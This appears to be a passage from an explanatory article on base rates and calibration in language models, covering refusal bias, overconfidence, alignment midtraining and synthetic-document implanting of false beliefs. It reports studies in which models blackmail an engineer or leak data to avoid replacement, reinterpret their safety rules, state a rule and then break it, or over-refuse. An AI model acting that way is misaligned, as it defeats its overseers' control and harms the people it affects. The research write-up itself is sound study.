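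The 22% appears to be the ratio of refusals to other examples, because the 17,795 refusals are only 18% of the 98,648 training examples. Raising this ratio from 22% to 26% multiplies the odds of refusing by just 1.18, enough to move a probability of 46% to 50%. A sharp increase in refusals would therefore require many questions with a refusal probability already close to the cut-off, or some other cause. Katerenchuk and colleagues do not give the refusal rate at each ratio, so it is hard to tell which.

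The order of training mattered much more than these small changes in ratio. Staged training began with the external data, which contained few if any refusals. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of questions.

| Training data | Questions refused | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| External only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal only, with refusals | 45 | 24 | 21 |
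| All mixed together | 120 | 47 | 73 |
| In two stages | 34 | 19 | 15 |

Refusals made up 18% of the mixed data, and the resulting model refused 46.5% of the questions. In the second stage of staged training they made up 46% of the data, yet that model refused 13.2%. If a model can detect whether the documents contain an answer, more refusals in training should not make it refuse more often, just as a perfect blood test gives the right probabilities after any rebalancing. The mixed model seems to have learned this distinction badly. Its average answer quality was also lower, at 3.28 out of 10 compared with 5.91 for the staged model, although its many refusals may account for part of that.

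The mixed model correctly refused 47 questions, so at least 18% of the test questions had no answer in the documents. The final model refused only 31 questions, so it must have answered at least 16 of the unanswerable ones. GPT-4.1's refusal rate of 20.2% is close to the 18% minimum, although Katerenchuk and colleagues describe it as excessive. Some of GPT-4.1's refusals were probably wrong, since it scored lower (0.900 against 0.936) on a measure that combines the correctness of answers with the share of answerable questions that get one.

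### Biased or rightly unsure

A higher base rate for "I don't know" makes a model decline more questions of every kind, while getting better at recognizing unanswerable questions makes it decline more of those. Telling these effects apart requires measuring refusal rates separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 logic questions whose answer was always "true" or "false". When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points, to about 60%. They chose "Cerulean" almost as often when it replaced "Unknown", and one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on multiple-choice questions about science,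 medicine and other subjects.

When Ling and colleagues removed the extra "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined. Guessing would give 50%, so if the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew about a third. By the same calculation, they knew nearly 60% of the answers in the full set, where they scored 79%, so the questions they declined were harder than average. They also chose "Unknown" far more often on separate questions where it was the correct answer. The models have some skill at recognising what they can't answer, but they also abstain too readily. The researchers' conclusion that the abstention was a bias and not an inability to answer is therefore only partly right.

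Instruction tuning, which finetunes a model to follow requests, seems to contribute to this bias. Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 before and after it. In the two smallest, tuning raised both accuracy and wrongful abstention. In the two largest, accuracy still improved, but the increase in wrongful abstention mostly disappeared. Ling and colleagues argue that the training examples don't distinguish questions that nobody could answer from ones that are merely hard, since both get the same reply. They did not measure how common such replies were in the training data, so their results don't show that the proportion of these replies caused the bias. Finetuning can also weaken abstention. On AbstentionBench, an earlier benchmark that they cite, finetuning made models 24% worse at abstaining when they should.

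### Overconfidence from other causes

A shifted base rate moves probability towards a particular answer, while an overconfident model gives too much probability to whichever answer it ranks highest. In the terms used for clinical models, a shifted base rate is mainly an error in the calibration intercept, and overconfidence is an error in the calibration slope. Finetuning can cause overconfidence even if every answer is equally common in the data.

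One cause of overconfidence after finetuning is training on facts that the model already knows. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then finetuned it on six mixes of known and unknown questions. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, and a share of one fifth was enough to harm it. With only known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% on both right and wrong answers. This resembles training on separable data, where growing confidence keeps lowering the loss. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

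Removing questions the model already knows does not reliably improve calibration. Discarding a quarter of them improved it on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues use the model's current loss on each training example to judge whether it already knows the answer, and discourage high confidence only on the examples it is judged to know. This reduced Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error by 57% on average compared with ordinary finetuning. On the science questions, the error fell from 11.2% to 2.5% without loss of accuracy, while temperature scaling only reduced it to 9.9%. Wang and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger ones is unknown.

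Preference training is another cause. It shows a model pairs of replies and makes the one people preferred more probable. If 70% of people prefer one reply, a model that matched their preferences would give it 70% of the two replies' combined probability. In practice, training often pushes that share much higher. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) that this effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option even when that option is wrong.

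The researchers studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with calibration errors of 14% to 20%. Further finetuning on 3,000 exam questions reduced these errors to between 2.4% and 6.5%, compared with 6.0% to 11.3% for temperature scaling. On a different set of exam questions, temperature scaling was slightly better for two of the four models. The researchers chose these models because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B because it was already decently calibrated. The four models' starting errors may therefore be larger than is typical after preference training.

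Finetuning on exam questions causes overconfidence in one study and corrects it in the other, probably because the models in the second study began with high confidence in many wrong answers. Cross-entropy penalises such answers heavily, so early training mostly reduces misplaced confidence. Xiao and colleagues found that a stronger version of their finetuning, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised one model's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left a calibration error of 9.0%, compared with 2.4% for the milder version.

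### Stated confidence in 2026

Companies often don't reveal their models' token probabilities, so users have to ask a model how confident it is. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

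Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and usually stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in this test.

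Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. Stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.143. Gemini scored better than that, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, for the answers it got right. Not every model was overconfident, since Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as harmless underconfidence. Some colours are more common for kiosks than others, so the models may have used these base rates to guess better than chance without reflecting them in their stated probabilities.

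### Dividing out the bias at the prompt

Users can correct a model's bias towards certain answers without retraining it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 prompts with a few labelled examples and found that it favoured labels that were common in the prompt or appeared near the end. It also favoured words that are common on the web. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

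Zhao and colleagues' remedy, *contextual calibration*, replaces the text to be classified with something meaningless, such as "N/A", to measure the model's bias. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, or odds of 1.62. Dividing all the odds by 1.62 makes "N/A" neutral. It also lowers a review's probability of being positive from 60% to 48%, which changes its label to negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for a positive label from 50% to 61.8%. The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues note that their aim differs from statistical calibration. The division would not correct overconfidence.

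*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) shows that "N/A" is not always neutral. One of its tasks asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two match, so the model leans towards "yes". Contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9% on this task. *Batch calibration* instead estimates the bias by averaging the model's predictions over unlabelled real inputs, and about ten are enough. Across 13 tasks, average accuracy was 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

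Both methods resemble prior correction, which divides the model's probabilities by the class proportions in the training data and multiplies them by the real ones. Nobody knows the proportions behind a language model's bias, so these methods estimate the bias from the model's outputs, much as some corrections for image classifiers use the learned prior instead of class counts. They also skip the multiplication, so they assume that every answer is equally common. If only 10% of reviews are positive, the user still has to divide the corrected odds that a review is positive by 9.

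This assumption is a particular problem for batch calibration, because an average over real inputs includes the real base rate as well as the model's bias. Suppose 90% of the reviews are positive and an unbiased model's predictions average 90%. Batch calibration treats those 9-to-1 odds as bias and divides the odds of each prediction by 9, which turns a correct prediction of 80% into 31%. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) warns that batch calibration lowers accuracy when the true shares are extreme, and applies only part of the correction by raising the estimated bias to the power 0.75.

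Contextual calibration can also fail when labels have several tokens. A long label has a tiny probability after "N/A", so dividing by that probability can make the model choose it almost every time. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that contextual calibration reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 54.2 to 15.4. Adjusting each label's probability for its length before dividing raised the score to 63.5. This version still hurt performance on two datasets where the examples in the prompt already showed every label.

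Dividing out a model's bias can't make it accurate if its scores don't depend on the input. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, asked five models to classify texts using pairs of label words, some of them arbitrary, such as "circle" and "square". In 45 of 86 conditions, the models gave nearly every text the same label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of these. Batch calibration evened out the labels in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36, because in the other nine the model's scores held no information about the text. The models favoured the word that was more common on the web in only 7 of the 14 cases where the frequencies clearly differed, so word counts are a poor guide to a model's bias.

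Refusals are harder to correct with batch calibration because they have no natural target rate. In the logic experiment by Ling and colleagues, the models chose "Unknown" about a third of the time, although it was never the correct answer. Batch calibration pushes each of three options towards a third, so it would have barely changed that rate.

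## Steering behaviour by adding documents about AI

The web has many stories, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Language models learn from these texts, and developers then ask them to play an AI assistant. Researchers call an AI's behaviour *aligned* if it serves the intentions of its developers and users, and *misaligned* if it goes against them, such as lying to avoid replacement. A model trained on many texts about misaligned AI might assign a high probability to an AI assistant misbehaving, and so misbehave when prompted to act as one. Developers could counter this by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data.

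Under the source-mixture formula, adding documents about trustworthy assistants should raise the odds of good behaviour, and adding documents about untrustworthy ones should lower them. Both effects should be largest when the prompt gives few other clues. For example, a prompt that says only "You are an AI assistant" leaves open whether the assistant is trustworthy, much as a neutral opening leaves open whether a dragon is friendly. Several experiments from 2026 can be used to test this base-rate account.

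### One per cent of the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on the unaltered text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained two more models on the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In these documents, written as research papers, news articles or film plots, an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

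The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated about 2,800 positive and 2,800 negative documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which are based on textbooks and test whether the effect carries over to new questions.

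They also trained models that saw the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Synthetic documents | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| None, texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Positive, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
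| Positive, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Positive, at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Negative, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Negative, at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |

Before post-training, the results moved in the direction the base-rate account predicts, except that negative documents added throughout training had no effect on the textbook questions. The positive documents worked about as well on the textbook questions as on the article questions, so the models had not just memorised answers, although the two sets of questions share a format and many topics.

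The account explains the size of the effects less well. Positive documents throughout training cut the odds of a misaligned choice from 0.81 (45% of choices) to 0.10, a factor of 8. Suppose this happened because they made texts about well-behaved AI eight times as common. The original training data would then have had 0.81 texts about badly behaved AI for each text about well-behaved AI, and the researchers would have added 7 more of the latter. Adding 7 negative texts instead should have raised the odds to 7.8, or 89% misaligned choices, but the actual figure was 51%. Part of the mismatch may come from the test. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50% whatever it has learned about AI. The baseline model had the strongest such bias, so its 45% may be a poor measure of how it expects an AI to behave.

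Timing mattered more than quantity. The models given the documents only at the end of training had 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth of the "throughout" models' total, but their choices changed most. The documents made up half of their last billion tokens, and a model fits its most recent data best, as the experiment that put mathematics first or last showed. Recency does not explain the results of the midtraining-only models. Their midtraining data contained the same 1% of synthetic documents as the "throughout" models' data, and they had trained on none before. But with negative documents, they made misaligned choices 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the "throughout" models. The model trained on negative documents from the start became less misaligned early in midtraining, although the documents' share of its data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues do not have an explanation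 for these results.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the scenario documents. The researchers suggest this is because the scenario documents resemble the test questions more closely, and because most of a novel's tokens describe plot and scenery. Both reasons fit the source formula, since a question about an AI's successor is poor evidence that the text comes from an adventure story.

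After post-training, the average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% with positive documents throughout training, and to 47% with positive documents added late. The largest falls were from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physics. Negative documents throughout training also lowered the average, to 46%, so the loss probably has little to do with good behaviour itself. The researchers did only one training run per mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

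### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The gap narrowed, but the model trained on positive documents throughout still made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the baseline. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on the discussion site Alignment Forum, reported that further harmless finetuning moved models back towards their rates before post-training. The February 2026 version found no such return after finetuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming.

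The base-rate account cannot explain one effect of the negative documents. The model trained on them throughout ended with 27% misaligned choices, fewer than the baseline. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour represents that behaviour more distinctly, which makes it easier to train away. But the models given the negative documents late in training ended at 45% and 46%, worse than the baseline, so any such benefit depends on timing.

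Better ordinary training may achieve as much as the positive documents. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained without these documents, but with far more data and additional reinforcement learning, and it made misaligned choices on 15% of the article questions. Tice and colleagues' safety training conversations were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. The documents may therefore have made a large difference partly because the post-training did not cover what the test measured.

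### A larger model and less similar tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 positive documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of negative ones, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using example solutions and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems. It left out safety training so as not to obscure the documents' effect.

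The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. OpenAI then ran seven chat tests. One measured deception in replies to real ChatGPT conversations, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who planned to replace it. The models trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The positive model did better on the blackmail test, and the negative model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In agent tests, where a model uses tools to work on a task and may be able to cheat, the three models had similar average scores.

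The base-rate account can explain why the effect faded. A coding task with files and failing tests looks nothing like a film plot about a rogue AI, so the documents should have little influence on what the model predicts there. But the account can't explain why positive and negative documents both seemed to help. On every chat test, the models trained on either kind did at least as well as the model trained on neither, and on two tests they did substantially better. OpenAI hypothesises that reading about alignment failures of any kind makes them more salient to the model, so that reinforcement learning teaches good behaviour more efficiently. Nobody has tested this. OpenAI also suggests that such documents might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, in which case the higher scores would not reflect better behaviour elsewhere.

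OpenAI mixed no ordinary text into the document stage, so a low share of documents in that stage cannot explain the weak effect, though 340 million tokens may still be too few. The experiment also included no safety training, so it could not show whether documents help a model apply its safety training to new situations, which is what Anthropic uses them for.

### Two reasons for liking the same cheese

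Some finetuning examples fit several motives equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, an Anthropic study, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then finetuned to state these same preferences. The first went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

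Bayes' rule predicts this result. The cheese examples are equally probable under both motives, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't change the odds set by the documents. OpenAI's results had raised the possibility that such documents work only by making values more salient. Here the content of the documents mattered too, because both copies were trained on explanations of the same preferences and salience alone cannot explain the difference between them.

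Li and colleagues next tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The documents discussed a *model spec* (a description of how the model should behave) that explained why fear of replacement leads to bad judgement. They then finetuned the models on simple conversations that showed the intended behaviour. The table gives the share of harmful actions for two open models.

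| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Finetuning with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then finetuning | 5% | 7% |

With 41 million tokens of these documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less finetuning data to reach the same rate of harmful actions. However, Qwen3-32B reached a rate of almost zero without the documents when it was finetuned on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning. This also fits the account, because enough informative examples should outweigh any starting odds.

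The study also compared three specs built on the same five rules, with equal amounts of training text for each. One gave only the rules, one added explanations and one added more detailed rules. Models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. The account does not address this difference, because it deals with how often documents show a behaviour and not with whether they explain it.

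### Blackmail as a story

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic used documents to reduce misbehaviour in its models. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Given an agent task, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Under the source formula, the name Claude is evidence for the character that safety training had shaped, so removing it gives other AI characters more weight.

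Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what the model expects of AI characters by generating stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, none specifically about blackmail, significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Stories did little to improve the models of Tice and colleagues, which were probably much smaller. The Anthropic stories also give the AI's reasons for its decisions, which may have made them more useful.

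Another of their experiments separates the effect of giving reasons for good behaviour from the effect of how often good behaviour appears in the training data. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined a chance to misbehave reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%. The model behaved well in every example of both sets, so the frequency of good behaviour cannot explain the difference. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test.

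The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model. This differs from OpenAI's result, but Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Kutasov and colleagues compared models with and without the documents, but report no comparison with negative documents, which did about as much good as positive ones in OpenAI's chat tests, so it is hard to say how much of the fall to 19% came from the good conduct the documents describe.

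### Asking what "1+1" means

This kind of training can also teach a model the wrong base rate. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to give Gemini 3 Flash several good traits by training it on documents about the model and then on example conversations. One trait was asking for clarification when a request is unclear. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but too few of them had clear requests, so always asking was an easy way to lower the loss.

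The team also found smaller shifts of the same kind in the model's style. Many of the example replies used in training opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise, as did 52% of the finetuned model's replies. Retraining without those examples reduced the figure to 41%. Mixing in ordinary conversations also helped prevent odd behaviour. The documents improved results on most but not all of the team's safety tests, and early attempts often severely damaged the model's general abilities.

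### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animals, a value that companies rarely train for, which makes the effect of added documents easier to see. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented this concern as normal and sensible, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 questions about animal welfare, graded by another model, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%. The copies' training data differed in amount as well as format, since the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens that counted towards the loss.

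Both copies then trained on general instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were both 52%. The advantage disappeared because the document-trained model's score fell and the other model's rose. Brazilek and Tidmarsh contrast this with the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found, and suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because their own documents came after the model had become an assistant. Their documents also contained much less text, about 5 million tokens compared with 5.5 billion.

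In a separate experiment, documents that described AI assistants as compassionate worked better than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI. This may be because, under the source formula, a question addressed to an AI assistant makes texts about AI assistants a more likely source for the answer. Models trained on the animal documents also scored higher on compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. A change in the probability the models assign to concern for animals would not cause this by itself, so the models must have linked the two kinds of compassion, perhaps as traits of one character.

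### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could control which motive the training data supported. An AI clerk in an invented world assigns ships' crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After general instruction training, they finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter ranked first was also the cheapest.

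In tests where the two disagreed, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the finetuning examples with assignments in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the other 98% of the examples are equally probable under both motives and so provide no evidence about which one the clerk has. In the 164 examples where the motives conflicted, the clerk always chose the cheapest crew, so a model that fits the finetuning data should do the same.

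A stricter test uses a control model trained on ordinary text instead of the charter documents. The table shows the share of choices that followed the charter and the share that followed the price. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining | Finetuning | Charter | Cheapest crew | Odds of charter over price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | Ambiguous only | 90% | 7% | 13 |
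| Ordinary text | Ambiguous only | 37% | 55% | 0.67 |
| Charter documents | 2% favour price | 13% | 82% | 0.16 |
| Ordinary text | 2% favour price | 5% | 92% | 0.05 |

With ambiguous examples, the documents multiplied the odds of following the charter by about 19, but with conflicting examples the factor was only 3. If the documents and the examples had contributed separately to the log-odds, as a base rate and a blood test do, the factor would have stayed at 19 and the model would have followed the charter in about half the conflicts. The finetuning seems to have removed most of the documents' influence instead of outweighing it. With a billion tokens of documents, the model followed the charter only 17% of the time after the conflicting examples, compared with 13% with fewer documents. Baines and colleagues trained most of these models only once, so the exact factors are uncertain.

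The documents also worked better when they showed the behaviour than when they only described it. In a smaller model with 12 billion parameters, charter-following after ambiguous finetuning was 22% without charter documents, 65% with the usual ones and 37% with documents that contained no worked examples. Rules missing from the finetuning examples were another weak point. These examples all followed the charter but did not cover two of its seven clauses, which appeared only in the documents. Where the right choice depended on one of these two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. A rate of 53% is well short of what developers need if they rely on documents to cover situations they cannot demonstrate.

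### Endorsing a rule without following it

Baines and colleagues also tested the 90% and 13% models in ordinary chat. The two did about equally well on a quiz about the charter and listed its criteria equally fully when asked how they would choose a crew. In everyday dilemmas, they were about equally likely to favour following a rule over making a profit. In an experiment with another model, one that reasoned in writing before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

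Other studies found similar gaps. After training on constitution documents, Anthropic's models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked "what do you think" rather than "what does Claude think", and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The Google DeepMind team's first document-trained models could name the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

The AI's chat answers and its assignments did not move together, as they should have if the documents had changed a single expectation about how it behaves. The source formula allows for this because it gives every context its own odds. The 164 conflicting examples were all crew assignments, and they changed little outside that task, including the charter's standing in chat. But the animal documents changed answers about people, and the formula can't be used to predict which contexts will shift together. A developer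 who wants to know whether added documents have changed how a model acts therefore has to test its actions, since a test of its stated values would have missed the fall from 90% to 13%.

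## Whether beliefs move along with behaviour

The AI clerk that quoted its charter and then chose the cheapest crew shows that a model can know a rule without acting on it. Training on documents about AI could also change what a model treats as fact when developers only wanted to change how it acts. A model trained on thousands of reports of trustworthy AI might behave better but also underestimate how often AI systems misbehave. To find out whether this happens, researchers need a way to measure what a model believes.

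### Five ways to test a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A researcher can test whether the model believes this in several ways:

- Direct answers: ask what temperature to use.
- Use in related tasks: ask for a smart oven's control program, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
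- Resistance to challenge: tell the model that it was trained on something false, or have another model argue against the claim.
- Internal representation: check whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity for true statements or for false ones.
- Stated probability: ask how likely the claim is, or read off the probability of the answer "true".

The last test comes closest to measuring calibration, as this article uses the term, because only a probability can be compared with an observed frequency.

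Different tests of whether a model believes a fact can disagree. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the models answered direct questions about as well but used the fact much less when reasoning about its consequences.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) argue in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that behaviour alone cannot prove belief. They trained a model to act on any false fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, and counted a reply as showing belief only if it used the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the share of such replies rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 other facts. Further training that penalised citing the prompt raised the share on several tests, but the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source. They therefore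 translated the network's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These appeared no more often for the tagged false facts than for true ones, which is better evidence of belief than the replies, though still indirect.

### Which of 24 false facts took hold

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts, usually one at a time, on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model already trained as an assistant. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true and had a language model use it to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters. They then finetuned the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. This method is called *synthetic document finetuning*.

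| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the belief hold under challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Yes |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not |

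The plausible facts affected how models did related tasks, and the models stuck to them through four rounds of argument with another model. Putting a false fact in the prompt also affected related tasks, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Models did not hold to blatant errors consistently. The one trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

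In a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reflection had almost no effect on the implanted beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

The internal tests gave a similar ranking. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on subjects the probes had not seen. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have been responding to the style of the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages.

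A fact's plausibility before training, meaning the probability that the original model gave to the false option, explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. This fits the idea that a belief starts from a prior and the documents add evidence. Belief in most facts emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped with blatant errors. Scores for recent events are high partly because the original model already found many of those claims plausible.

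Replacing well-known institutions in the documents with invented ones, or removing all signs of authority, made little difference to the models, though a careful reader would have given the documents less weight.

### A drug that kept coming up

One implanted fact concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Without further precautions, a model trained on it might mention Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced such mentions by adding the web pages, and further by placing a tag before each synthetic document. The final models still mentioned their implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

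This is a shift in the base rate of topics. If every document in the finetuning data concerns Relyvrio, the model lowers its loss by expecting the drug in any text. When an equal number of web pages is mixed in, only half the documents concern it. The model can then use the tag to tell the two halves apart, so by the source formula it should treat untagged text as an ordinary web page, where Relyvrio is rare.

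A higher base rate for a topic is different from belief in a claim about it. When the researchers told models they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the implanted subject. They named it about as often when told the information was true. The tag reduced unwanted mentions without weakening the belief much.

The shift also appears inside the network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the traces that narrow finetuning leaves in a model's activations, and Slocum and colleagues found them in a small model even when it was reading unrelated web pages. Training on fewer documents reduced the traces but also weakened the belief.

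### Documents that deny their own claims

A model finetuned on documents labelled as fiction can still come to believe what they describe, an effect known as *negation neglect*. Mayne and colleagues (2026), cited by Baines and colleagues, show that models can learn implanted knowledge imperfectly when the documents contain negations.

In one test, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the blatant errors but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible claims. When asked, the models easily recognised the documents as false, so they either didn't use this ability during training or learned the claims anyway.

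The source formula would predict a better result, because a warning should mark out a separate kind of text and the false claim should become more common only in texts with the warning. The formula may fail here because the ordinary pages in the mixture seldom mention Roman concrete, so the model gets little training in answering the same question correctly without the warning. That would also explain why the tag kept Relyvrio out of career advice without undoing the belief about the drug.

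Another version did prevent the beliefs. The researchers trained a model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the facts, which they suggest it had learned as part of a role. The same instruction worked less well with documents, so the format seems to matter as well as the wording.

### Tyrell Corporation and other invented companies

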